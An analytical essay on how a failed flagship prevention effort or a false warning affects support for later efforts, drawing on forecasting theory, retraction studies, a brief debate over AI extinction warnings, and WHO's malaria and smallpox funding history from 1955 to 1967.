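# How a failed flagship safety effort or a false warning affects support for the next one

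## The question and the routes from one failure to the next

In May 1966 the World Health Assembly, the meeting of member states that governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved funding for an intensified campaign against smallpox with 60 votes, two more than required. WHO's older campaign to eradicate malaria was then in serious difficulty. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history of smallpox eradication, reports that the idea of eradicating a disease had largely lost credibility.

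The question is whether the failure of a prominent effort to prevent harm, or a well-publicized warning that does not come true, makes it harder for the next effort to win belief, staff and money. It matters to people who plan vaccination campaigns, issue storm warnings, fund research or warn about artificial intelligence, because the answer affects what a successor should do. If the audience has stopped believing, the successor has to show how it differs from the effort that failed. If the only obstacle is that the older effort holds the budget, a better argument will not free the money. Some failures may help the next team by showing it what to avoid.

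A *flagship effort* is a programme, institution, bill or campaign prominent enough that outsiders judge a whole cause by it. *Credibility* is how far an audience believes that a warner's claims are true or that an organisation can do what it promises. *Spillover* is a change in support for one effort caused by the failure of another. It is hard to establish because, when a new programme runs short of money after an old one fails, the failure may not be the cause.

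### Four things that go by the name of failure

An effort may miss its goal, as the malaria campaign did. The campaign cost more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, according to *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with the man who led the smallpox programme.

A sponsor may also abandon an effort regardless of its results. During the global financial crisis, the Australian government subsidised home insulation, then shut the scheme down after four young apprentices died on the job.

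A *false alarm* is a warning of an event that does not occur, such as a hurricane warning for a coast that the storm then misses. The warning may still have been justified when the forecaster gave it.

Lastly, a warning may look wrong because people acted on it. Warnings about the year-2000 computer bug are the usual example, to the extent that repairs kept the computers running.

These cases offer different evidence about the next effort. A missed goal may reveal something about a method, while a cancellation may reveal only how much trouble a sponsor will tolerate. The Australian scheme, discussed in *Revisiting the study of policy failures* (Bovens and 't Hart, 2016), illustrates this. Its four deaths in about 200,000 installations were a better safety record than the industry average. But the deaths came within a few weeks of one another, and the press and the parliamentary opposition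 took them up. The government's statistics did not dispel the impression of a mess, and the responsible minister lost the job.

Bovens and 't Hart distinguish measured performance from the reputation conferred by the media, legislatures and courts, and find the two only weakly related. Their starkest comparison concerns blood contaminated with HIV in the early years of AIDS. Most countries adopted similar measures at about the same time. In France, infections were limited, but the affair forced several ministers out and put a former prime minister before a criminal court. Spain's authorities performed far worse and many avoidable infections followed, but there were few or no political consequences. An earlier effort's reputation carries over to its successor more directly than its performance does, so a programme that fails with little public attention may leave its successor no bad reputation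 to overcome.

The *false-alarm ratio* is the share of warnings that are not followed by the event. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) writes it as FX / (FO + FX), where FX is the number of forecasts not followed by the event and FO is the number that were. If a forecaster issues 20 warnings in 1,000 days and the event follows five of them, the ratio is 15/20, or 75%. The agency notes that the denominator is sometimes the total number of cases instead, which would make the ratio for the same record 15/1,000, or 1.5%. Figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

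Good forecasting can still produce a high false-alarm ratio. Someone who warns at a one-in-four chance of disaster should expect three false alarms for every hit, and that can be a sensible policy if a missed disaster does far more harm than a needless evacuation. Counting each of those false alarms as a mistake is *outcome bias*, which means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known when it was made.

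Repeated warnings can weaken people's response in two ways that look alike from outside. In the *cry-wolf effect*, people respond less because earlier warnings were false alarms. In *warning fatigue*, they respond less because of the number or length of warnings, whether or not they were false. A run of accurate warnings could therefore cause fatigue but not a cry-wolf effect, and a forecaster who improves accuracy without issuing fewer warnings would remedy only the cry-wolf effect.

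When people heed a warning, successful prevention can make the warning look exaggerated. This is called the *prevention paradox*, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that name in 1981 for a different observation, that most cases of a disease can arise among the many people at low or moderate risk. The paradox is a hazard for people who issue warnings, but it is also a convenient excuse, because anyone whose prediction failed can say that the prediction prevented the event. Whether the excuse holds depends on what happened where people took no precautions.

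### Five routes to the next effort

The most familiar route is a change in belief. An audience sees an effort fail and thinks less of the people behind it, the method, or the cause as a whole. Lower confidence is correct when the failed effort and the next one have a *shared cause* of failure, meaning a reason the first failed that would also defeat the second, such as an incapable sponsor or an unworkable method. If belief is the route, confidence should drop only after news of the failure spreads, among people who heard it, and most steeply for efforts that resemble the one that failed.

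A similar pattern appeared in Britain after a sex scandal at the aid agency Oxfam in 2018. The scandal involved misconduct rather than a missed goal, but it raises the same question of who shares the damage. Sight Magazine reported a survey of 1,000 people in which 54% expressed substantial confidence in charities, down from 60% a few months before. The researchers had expected a steeper fall. They thought it was modest because the scandal had mainly affected aid and development agencies, which the public already trusted less, and had not harmed other charities.

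A programme can run short of money without any loss of trust. *Crowding out* is the loss of money or staff to another effort drawing on the same budget. Henderson and Klepac report that malaria took 20% or more of all the funds available to WHO during the 1960s, which constrained other disease programmes. A thriving malaria campaign would have had the same effect. The signs of crowding out are that the shortage begins before anyone calls the older effort a failure, also affects unrelated work on the same budget, and eases when the older effort releases its money. However, a failing programme may take more of the common budget than a healthy one. As voluntary contributions for malaria dwindled, WHO needed more from its regular budget just to keep the campaign at its existing level. When donors lose faith in one programme, others on the same budget can therefore lose money too.

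Leaders and experts also have personal reasons for caution. A director who publicly backed one failed effort may decline to back another, even one with decent prospects, because a second failure would do them so much personal harm. Signs of this would include public support combined with private obstruction, and refusals on principle that do not examine the new plan. The most important sign would be that, among people with the same information, those with more reputation at stake pull back further. In the smallpox case, the official history records that UNICEF, discouraged by the malaria campaign, refused support as a matter of policy. WHO's Director-General feared that the programme would further undermine the organisation's credibility, but also believed that eradication was unachievable. Because one person can both doubt a programme and fear the damage from its failure, a refusal alone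 does not show which led to it.

Opponents can also use a failure to argue against the next effort. *Towards productive functions* (Derwort, Jager and Newig, 2018) reviewed 111 articles on the failure of policies and public institutions and found accounts of rivals who blame a government, or a policy's proponents, in order to advance solutions they already preferred. The signs of this route are that the people citing the failure already opposed the cause and cite it most when a decision is near. These signs show only that opponents found the argument useful. The failure harmed the next effort by this route only if the argument persuaded someone who was undecided.

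The remaining route is that a failure helps the next effort, because the next effort's planners learn from it. Trein and Vagionaki argue in *Why policy failure is a prerequisite for innovation in the public sector* that governments often need a failure before they will learn or innovate. If planners do learn this way, the new plan should differ from the old one where the old one went wrong, documents from the time should give the failure as the reason, and the change should improve results. The 1966 smallpox plan meets at least the first condition, since it called for case reporting from the start, whereas the malaria plan had left it to the end of the main attack.

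Institutions have learned little from many of their failures. Dunlop (2017) introduces the studies in *Policy Learning and Policy Failure* by observing that officials have failed to draw valuable lessons from such experiences. NASA appeared to have reformed after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, but the investigation into the loss of Columbia in 2003 found that the agency had learned less than it thought. Derwort and colleagues list several obstacles to learning, including entrenched routines and the avoidance of blame. A resignation can relieve the pressure on an institution and so prevent reform. Only about a quarter of the articles in Derwort and colleagues' review dealt with desirable consequences of failure, and most of those offered little beyond the general point that failure creates an opportunity for reform or learning.

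### Why the routes are hard to tell apart

Efforts are more likely to fail when the problem is hard, the sponsor is weak or the promise is extravagant, and the next effort in the same field often faces the same conditions. Those conditions, rather than the earlier failure, may explain why the next effort is poorly funded. Donors may also lose interest in a cause before the first effort fails, in which case their withdrawal contributes to that failure and leaves the next effort short of money.

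The label "failure" also adds bias. If efforts come to be called failures partly because they lose a public argument, as Bovens and 't Hart maintain, then a list of well-known failures is already a list of efforts that lost support. Cases drawn from it will show a connection between failure and lost support whether or not the failures did any damage. The list also omits efforts that nobody dared to propose, which biases it in the opposite direction.

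The effect of a failure is also hard to isolate because a cause has, by definition, few flagship efforts, and there is rarely an otherwise similar one that did not fail. In 2005, a team led by the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang announced that it had isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo. *Science* retracted the paper within a year, amid findings of fraud, and the South Korean government curtailed its investment in stem-cell research for five years. Officials may have concluded that the science was weak, or they may have wanted to avoid further embarrassment. Researchers cannot observe how the budget would have changed without the scandal.

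Budgets change for many other reasons. The 1966 vote was on WHO's entire budget, and some governments objected to how fast it was growing, so a vote against it was not necessarily a vote against smallpox eradication. Several routes may also operate at once and partly cancel out. If distrust drives some donors away from a new programme while a better design attracts others, total funding may hardly change, and anyone who looks only at the total will conclude that the old failure had no effect.

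### Evidence that can separate them

Dates are the easiest evidence to check. A yearly budget series shows whether money left before or after the failure became public, and whether it went to a rival on the same budget or out of the field entirely. The trend before the failure matters as much as the change after it. The development-policy blog Devpolicy compared Australians' trust in non-governmental organisations before and after the Oxfam scandal and found a difference of a fifth of a point on an 11-point scale, small enough to be due to chance. Earlier research pointed, if anything, to a gentle decline in trust, so the scandal probably didn't interrupt a rise.

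Recorded votes show who changed sides, but only if the vote was on the effort itself. Stated reasons are more direct evidence but can mislead, since a funder may find it easier to say in public that "the budget is too large" than "we no longer trust you". Letters and internal minutes from the time deserve more weight than speeches, and much more than memoirs, which are written after the outcome is known.

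The strongest evidence comes from matched cases, and the best model is a study of scientific papers. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) started with 1,104 retracted biomedical articles and used an algorithm that compares subject keywords to find about 60,000 earlier articles on closely related topics. They compared these with 110,000 control articles from the same journals and periods. After a retraction, the related articles lost about 6% of their citations relative to the controls, roughly a tenth of the loss for the retracted article itself, and the effect grew over time. New publications in the affected fields also fell, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply.

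Because retractions happen for different reasons, the researchers could investigate why they harmed neighbouring work. Retractions for plagiarism or a publisher's error, which leave the findings valid, had no broad effect on the field. This is consistent with readers losing confidence in a field when its results had become doubtful. But among retractions that left the findings worthless, fraud did far more harm to neighbouring work than honest mistakes did. And scientists in industry, who presumably worry less about how their citations reflect on them, reacted much less than academics. Both results suggest that some scientists were protecting their reputations.

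The inference is not conclusive. Unlike an honest mistake, fraud may give readers good reason to doubt other work in the area. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012) acknowledged in the working-paper version of *Retractions* that they could not rule out a reassessment of the fields' foundations. Even with more than a thousand failures and a control group, they could not fully separate the effects of belief and reputation. There are far fewer eradication campaigns and safety institutes, so arguments about them have to rely on dates, votes and what people wrote at the time.

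## How far one failure should lower confidence in the next effort

A failure may change how likely the next warning is to be right, or the next programme to succeed, but it usually does not change how high that probability must be to justify a response. People who reasonably lose some confidence after a failure can therefore still be wrong to stop responding.

### When a warning is worth heeding

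Meteorologists use the *cost–loss rule* to decide whether a forecast justifies a precaution. Let C be the cost of the precaution, L the loss it would avoid and p the probability of the event. Doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C whether or not the event occurs. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. The user should take this precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

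In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They put the cost of the villagers' response at $60 (six people losing an hour's work at $10 each) and the cost of a wolf attack at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if his estimates are sound, as many as 90% of his calls could be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable gave up after two or three.

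If an attack would lose the village 100 times what a response costs, the threshold for responding falls to a 1% chance of a wolf. The village then breaks even with 99 false alarms for every attack it averts. Villagers who ridicule a lookout after a single false alarm are in effect demanding near-certainty, and lookouts who fear ridicule will keep quiet about dangers worth guarding against. Aesop's boy lied, but people are now accused of "crying wolf" for honest warnings too.

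The loss in the rule is only the part that the precaution would prevent. If the villagers usually arrive in time to save half the sheep, the threshold doubles. The rule also gives strange results when the loss is enormous. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare its use for human extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely it is that God exists. Anyone who assigns a nearly unlimited value to preventing extinction can justify almost any precaution at almost any probability, and no number of false alarms would change the answer. Even when the loss is limited, the cost needs as much scrutiny as the loss, since halting a technology is a far greater cost than an hour of six villagers' time.

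### What a missed warning reveals about the warner

Suppose someone issues ten independent warnings, each of a 5% chance of disaster, and no disaster follows. The audience wants to know whether the warner is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, or exaggerates small risks. If the warner is calibrated, the probability of no disaster in all ten cases is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the true risk was only 0.1% each time, that probability is about 0.99.

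Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief from evidence, multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of those two probabilities. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the warner was calibrated should now lower it to about 38%. If one of the ten disasters had occurred, the same calculation would have raised the chance to 97%.

A single failed warning at 90% does much more damage to confidence in the warner. A calibrated warner's 90% warnings fail only one time in ten, whereas such a warning would almost certainly fail if the true risk was 0.1%. Someone who initially gave these two explanations even odds would now put the chance that the warner is calibrated at about 9%. Warnings at 5% would have to fail about 46 times in a row to lower confidence as much.

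These beliefs can then go back into the cost–loss rule. After ten misses, there is a 38% chance that the warner's figure is right, so the next 5% warning still implies a risk of about 1.9%. That justifies a response if the threshold is 1%, and the implied risk stays above the threshold until the warner has failed 30 times in a row. After one failed 90% warning, however, a 5% warning from the same person implies a risk of only about 0.5%, so the audience can reasonably ignore it.

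In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, Woods (2022) has the boy warn of a 5% chance of a wolf on each of three days. All the villagers come on the first day, some on the second and none on the third, when the wolf eats them. By the calculation above, villagers who began by giving the boy a 50% chance of being reliable should still have given him 47% on the third day, and put the chance of a wolf at 2.4%. With their lives at stake, they should have gone to look. Woods concludes that a run of false alarms is only weak evidence against an improbable catastrophe, and the calculation supports this for warnings at 5%.

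Readers of the parable know what the boy meant, so they can judge him more kindly than a real audience could. A commenter on the parable distinguishes a boy who reports a 5% chance of a wolf from one who shouts that there is a wolf whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5%. The villagers would have good reason to ignore the second boy, much as people ignore oversensitive car alarms. Woods expects the media to drop the probabilities and report that disaster is certain. A careful warner can then lose credibility over a claim that appeared only in the headline, unless the original wording is on record.

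The figures also depend on what the warner is compared with and whether the warnings are independent. If the alternative is a warner who doubles the true risk, so that the real chance was 2.5% each time, ten misses lower confidence only from 50% to 44%. If all ten warnings depend on one assumption, they may all fail together, in which case ten misses count as one and confidence falls only to 49%.

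### What a failed programme reveals about its successor

How far a failed programme should lower confidence in its successor depends partly on how likely the two are to share a cause of failure. In an illustrative case, an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the sponsor is incapable, which would give any programme it runs a 5% chance of success. If the sponsor is capable, the first programme has a 40% chance of success and the second, which is easier, has a 60% chance.

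Before either programme starts, the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the sponsor is incapable. The second programme has a 5% chance of success under an incapable sponsor and 60% under a capable one, which gives 43.5% overall. The first programme then fails. Failure was likely even under a capable sponsor, so the chance that the sponsor is incapable rises only to 40% in the observer's view. The second programme's chance of success falls to 37.8%.

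Now suppose the observer had thought the first programme 90% likely to succeed under a capable sponsor. Its failure would then be unlikely unless the sponsor was incapable. After the failure, the observer's estimate that the sponsor is incapable rises to 80%, and the second programme's estimated chance of success falls to 15.8%, even though its plan has not changed.

| | First programme thought 40% likely to succeed under a capable sponsor | First programme thought 90% likely to succeed under a capable sponsor |
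|---|---|---|
| Second programme's chance at the outset | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| After the first succeeds | 57.2% | 58.7% |
| After the first fails | 37.8% | 15.8% |

Overpromising therefore harms the next effort. High expectations add little to the benefit that effort gets from a success, but they greatly increase the damage from a failure. The harm depends on what the audience believed, so an observer who gave the first programme a 40% chance should lower their estimate for the second only to 37.8%, however strongly the sponsor promised success. That observer may still trust the sponsor's next promise less.

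If everyone already knew that the sponsor was weak, they would learn nothing new about it from another failure. If the successor can prove that its sponsor is capable, its chance of success is 60% whatever happened before. A successor therefore gains more from showing that the old cause of failure is absent than from promising more.

Whether a successor should lose funding because its chance of success has fallen depends on the stakes and the alternatives. A funder who values success at ten times a programme's cost could reasonably back it at any chance above 10%, so even 15.8% would be enough. But funders with a fixed budget also compare projects. If a rival with the same cost and benefit has a 40% chance, the small drop from 43.5% to 37.8% makes the rival the better choice.

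### When false alarms cost compliance

The cost–loss rule assumes that people respond to every warning. If false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect), the best threshold for issuing a warning is higher. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is in practice, but several have modelled its consequences.

In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold for warning, so a service that warns only above 60% gets 60% compliance. If precautions cost almost nothing, warning above a threshold t prevents a share t(1 − t²) of all losses. This share peaks at 38%, when t is 1/√3, or about 58%. A service that followed the ordinary rule and warned at 1% would prevent only 1% of losses, because only 1% of people would comply.

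The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest this might be justified because not everyone acts on warnings. But the public in their model is extremely impatient with false alarms. At a threshold of 1%, about half the warnings would be false alarms, and they assume that 99% of people would then ignore the warnings.

Roulston and Smith also tried milder assumptions. With a cost–loss ratio of 1%, a moderately intolerant public and fairly common high-probability forecasts, the best warning threshold was about 30%. Warning at 30% instead of 1% cut average costs by more than half. For rare events and a very intolerant public, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain forecasts, which hardly ever arose. This weakens the case for withholding early warnings of a rare catastrophe to protect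 credibility.

Missed disasters can also reduce trust. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulated 1,000 years of floods in a society whose trust rises after a correct warning and falls after a false alarm or a missed flood. In the model, people's preparedness depended equally on trust and memory of past floods. Even when precautions were free, issuing warnings at very low flood probabilities increased total damage, because the false alarms left people less prepared for later floods. In one run, a decade with repeated false alarms worsened the damage from a later flood that forecasters had correctly predicted.

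The best warning threshold in these simulations depended on which error reduced trust more. It was relatively high when a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a missed flood did. An agency that knows only that the public dislikes false alarms therefore cannot tell how far to raise its threshold. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their assumptions about trust, and that the cry-wolf effect in weather disasters is still debatable.

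Forecasters can also give people the probability instead of raising the threshold. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so it was worth buying only when the chance of loss exceeded 75%. When it did, students who saw the probability bought protection 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation. False alarms reduced compliance with later alarms in both groups, but more in the recommendation group. Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to the false certainty of unqualified advice, which is a small-scale form of overpromising.

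Public agencies often have to choose a warning level anyway, and their interests may differ from those of the people they warn. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) recommends writing down the loss from each combination of warning and outcome, then issuing the warning with the lowest expected loss. The researchers tested this method on heavy rain in Devon. The Met Office's existing tool issued fewer high-level warnings than their method did for a typical user, which suggested to them that the tool might not suit cautious people. If agencies published their losses, outsiders could see whether a high threshold for warning serves the public or mainly protects the forecaster from embarrassment.

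### Warnings that never come due

If a warning has no date and makes no prediction that could fail before the disaster, none of these calculations can lower confidence in the person who gave it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is functionally unfalsifiable. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of declaring, after the fact, that each new piece of evidence fits their theory.

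Part of this objection is sound. If a theory and its rival predict the same events for the next ten years, what happens in those years cannot favour either. Whoever gave the warning neither gains nor loses credibility, and any high confidence has to rest on the argument alone. A theory that could have fitted any outcome also deserves little credit for fitting the one that occurred. But a claim can be hard to test and still be true, and a confident prediction of safety can be just as hard to test. Barnett and colleagues also argue that the mostly harmless behaviour of current AI systems counts against the theory. If that behaviour can count against it, the theory is testable, and the dispute is about what it predicts.

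A postponed warning is different because its original date allows a test. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses a search for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. If the starting confidence that the letter is in the desk is L₀, and i of the n drawers have proved empty, the chance that it is in the desk is L₀(n − i)/(n − iL₀), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L₀/(n − iL₀). After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

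The same arithmetic applies to an 80% warning of a disaster within eight years, if each year is equally likely. After four quiet years, the warner can, without contradiction, be less confident that the disaster will happen within the eight years and more worried about the coming year. After eight quiet years, the warning counts as a miss, though the warner may have good reasons to issue another. An audience that began with even odds between this warner and a sceptic who put the risk at 1% should now give the warner a 17% chance of being the one who is right, and 4% after a second failed warning of the same kind. A warner who was certain from the start will never update, because a starting confidence of 100% stays at 100% in the formula however many drawers are empty.

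Keeping score works less well for very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. These numbers are so large partly because the true probabilities in the example are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so only one forecast in a hundred tests the difference. Several hundred independent warnings at 1%, all for risks that were really 0.1%, would usually be enough to reveal the exaggeration. Engineers can collect such a record for minor equipment faults, but there is no way to collect one for human extinction.

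So far, a good record on short-run questions is a poor substitute for a record on long-run ones. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, specialists and skilled generalist forecasters spent four months trying to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They consider this consistent with people seeking confirming evidence when the results are less likely to embarrass them. People who sincerely believe that the danger is decades away would also be expected to forecast this way.

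By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the skilled generalists had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. A participant who expected faster progress deserves credit for that but not for predicting catastrophe, because someone could expect the same progress and a safe outcome.

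Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have policymakers use forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, which are easier to check. Such forecasts can support a warning about a distant event only if they are explicitly linked to that event. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts AI with COVID-19, where researchers could test models based on data about hospital admissions and case severity against actual deaths.

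## Malaria eradication and the money for smallpox, 1955–1967

WHO's budgets and meeting records support part of the usual account, which is that the failure of malaria eradication nearly stopped smallpox eradication before it started. But member states had already rejected smallpox eradication once, before the malaria campaign existed. Henderson and Klepac come close to the usual account, stressing WHO's reluctance to back a second campaign and the narrow vote of 1966.

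In 1953 Brock Chisholm, WHO's first Director-General, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox that would cost WHO about $131,000 a year. Delegates from nine countries, including the United States, Britain and India, objected that smallpox was a regional or local problem and that too little was known about it. The British delegate warned that a campaign might be uneconomical and would not add to WHO's prestige. Only one of WHO's regional committees, the one for the Americas, showed any enthusiasm, and in May 1955 the World Health Assembly rejected the idea as unrealistic.

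At the same session it adopted malaria eradication almost without dissent. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* describes the malaria programme as vastly more costly and complex, and its feasibility as far more doubtful.

### Why malaria came first

Malaria eradication relied on DDT, an insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months after workers spray it on a wall. In the Venezuelan states with accurate death records, malaria deaths fell from a median of 173 per 100,000 people in 1941–1945 to 2 per 100,000 in 1949. When reports of DDT-resistant mosquitoes appeared in 1951, advocates argued that the world had to eradicate malaria before resistance made the insecticide useless.

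WHO's staff had favoured controlling malaria with a mixture of methods. Kamradt-Scott (2015), in *The WHO's Classical Approach to Disease Eradication*, recounts that they switched to eradication because member states insisted. WHO then suggested that eradication would take ten years and assured donors that they would have to pay only for a similarly short time. It called the programme global but left out most of sub-Saharan Africa. Such a large promise would make any failure more damaging to WHO's credibility.

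Earlier failures had not put governments off eradication. In 1909 a commission funded by the American philanthropist John D. Rockefeller set out to eradicate hookworm in the southern United States. The Rockefeller Foundation, established in 1913, extended that campaign to other countries and began another against yellow fever in 1918. Neither campaign succeeded, and by the end of the 1920s the foundation was facing criticism for backing eradication at all. In 1932 researchers found that wild animals also carried yellow fever, so campaigns in towns could not eradicate it. Then Fred Soper, a member of the foundation's staff, led a campaign that rid north-east Brazil of an invading African malaria mosquito in less than two years. The official history suggests that without this success, the failure against yellow fever might have discredited eradication more thoroughly. Soper became eradication's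 most ardent advocate and, from 1947, headed the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which later served as WHO's office for the Americas.

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the smallpox proposal at the Assembly and offered 25 million doses of vaccine. The Assembly accepted the proposal unanimously in 1959. WHO estimated that vaccinating all 977 million people in the infected countries would cost nearly $98 million, at ten cents each, and expected those countries to bear most of the cost. Nobody in the debate remarked on the gap between that sum and the small amount WHO proposed to spend. The Soviet Union had just returned after almost a decade's absence. Other countries were, as Henderson recalled, anxious to show solidarity, and the vote let them do so at little expense.

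The Cold War also affected which disease the United States, the largest donor, preferred. The historian Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, describes the malaria programme as heavily funded by the United States and closely identified with it. He sees the Soviet smallpox proposal as a bid to take the lead in international health. The American delegation stayed silent while others spoke in favour of the proposal. The United States government thought the Soviets could join the malaria programme if they wanted to cooperate on health. The malaria programme was still expanding in 1959, so this American reluctance was not a response to any failure.

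### What each campaign received

From 1959 to 1966, malaria received $107.9 million of the $396 million available to WHO, or 27%. Smallpox received $2.4 million, or 0.6%, including the value of donated vaccine. WHO's headquarters had 28 professionals working on malaria, five on leprosy, and only one medical officer and a secretary on smallpox. When the medical officer left in June 1963, a colleague took over the work part-time.

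By the end of 1965, WHO had appointed only five full-time smallpox advisers in the field. They and a part-time adviser in Nepal covered countries with fewer than 40 million inhabitants in total. About 1.7 billion people lived in infected countries in 1959.

Member states paid compulsory contributions into WHO's *regular budget*, which the Assembly approved each year. The rest of its money came from voluntary gifts and from agencies such as UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. The table gives the official history's figures for selected years, in millions of dollars.

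| Year | Regular budget, total | Malaria, regular budget | Smallpox, regular budget | Malaria, all sources | Smallpox, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 14.66 | 0.53 | 0 | 13.35 | 0.06 |
| 1961 | 19.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 14.55 | 0.18 |
| 1962 | 24.17 | 2.41 | 0.06 | 13.90 | 0.30 |
| 1964 | 33.87 | 5.70 | 0.08 | 13.27 | 0.54 |
| 1966 | 43.44 | 5.21 | 0.11 | 13.19 | 0.43 |
| 1967 | 51.34 | 6.22 | 2.40 | 14.20 | 3.12 |

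The timing is evidence against lost trust as the original cause of the shortage. Smallpox was already receiving almost no money in 1959, when the malaria campaign was four years old and growing. Even inside WHO, people began to worry seriously about the malaria campaign's difficulties only in the early 1960s, and governments and donors grew more alarmed around 1966.

These dates fit better with the explanation that malaria eradication crowded out smallpox, mainly by taking up outside money and the attention of WHO's leaders and of health ministries in countries that had both diseases. It took little of the compulsory contributions that could have paid for smallpox. From 1959 to 1961 malaria used only $1.3 million of the $50.5 million in WHO's regular budget.

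The pressure on the regular budget began in 1962. Voluntary gifts for malaria had fallen, and WHO moved $2 million of regular money into the malaria account that year, $4 million in 1963 and nearly $5.4 million in 1964. Between 1961 and 1964 the regular budget grew by $14.7 million, of which $5.4 million went to malaria and about $40,000 to smallpox. Some of the remaining $9 million only covered rising prices, but WHO estimated at the time that smallpox eradication needed a total of $10 million in outside help, or $2 million a year for five years. WHO could probably have found much of that sum if its leaders and member states had ranked smallpox higher. In 1964 the Assembly told the Director-General to supply vaccine and equipment, if necessary at the expense of lower-priority work, but he proposed less than $200,000 for smallpox in his next budget.

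Vaccine was also scarce. India had started a national vaccination campaign and expected to be short of 50 to 100 million doses a year, even with large gifts from the Soviet Union. After an emergency appeal in June 1963, 15 countries pledged about 15 million doses, but eighteen months later WHO had accepted only 6.6 million. Some of the vaccine was substandard. The reference laboratory tested samples only once enough had accumulated, so donors often waited 6 to 18 months for a result, and some sent their vaccine elsewhere in the meantime. A larger budget could have paid for faster testing, but few countries had laboratories able to produce more than token amounts of vaccine.

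### UNICEF's refusal

UNICEF was a principal donor to the malaria campaign and could have become one of the larger donors to the smallpox campaign. On 11 July 1962 its executive director, Maurice Pate, wrote to Marcolino Candau, Chisholm's successor as Director-General of WHO, that UNICEF would not, as general policy, support "a separate mass campaign for smallpox vaccination". Pate was willing to help countries that made vaccination part of their ordinary health services.

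The official history gives two explanations for this refusal. According to the main narrative, UNICEF had given substantial support to the malaria campaign and was not prepared to back another eradication programme. This explanation is close to crowding out. According to the chapter's summary, the malaria campaign's failure had discouraged UNICEF, which would be a loss of belief. Pate gives neither reason in the quoted part of his letter.

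The second explanation is doubtful for 1962 because malaria eradication was still gaining ground by its own measure. The share of people in malarious areas who lived where transmission was low enough for routine spraying to stop rose from 26% in 1959 to 59% in 1966. UNICEF may simply have disliked stand-alone campaigns, as Pate's offer implies. It did provide almost $250,000 worth of equipment for making smallpox vaccine between 1960 and 1966, and countries could keep using that equipment after any campaign ended.

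Discouragement over malaria is a more plausible motive by May 1965, when UNICEF's representative told the Assembly that UNICEF could not join a worldwide mass campaign against smallpox as it had against malaria. But Pate had taken the same position three years earlier, so the malaria campaign's growing troubles may have hardened UNICEF's policy without causing it.

### Candau's resistance

Candau repeatedly discouraged proposals to give smallpox its own budget. When the Peruvian delegate asked for one in 1961, along with a global programme as well defined as malaria's, Candau replied that he did not see what purpose it would serve. In 1963 an American delegate, C. L. Williams, pointed out that WHO planned to spend only $227,100 on smallpox the following year and argued for using the regular budget instead of waiting for voluntary contributions. P. M. Kaul, one of Candau's Assistant Directors-General,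 answered that he hoped such contributions would meet the need for vaccine. By the end of 1963 the smallpox account had received $7,880 in cash.

According to the official history, Candau had two main concerns. Malaria eradication was in trouble by 1963 and endangered WHO's credibility, and a special budget would imply that WHO was taking primary responsibility for a second eradication effort. He also expected that effort to fail. WHO's experts believed that countries had to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, which Candau, who had worked in Brazil, considered impossible in the Amazon.

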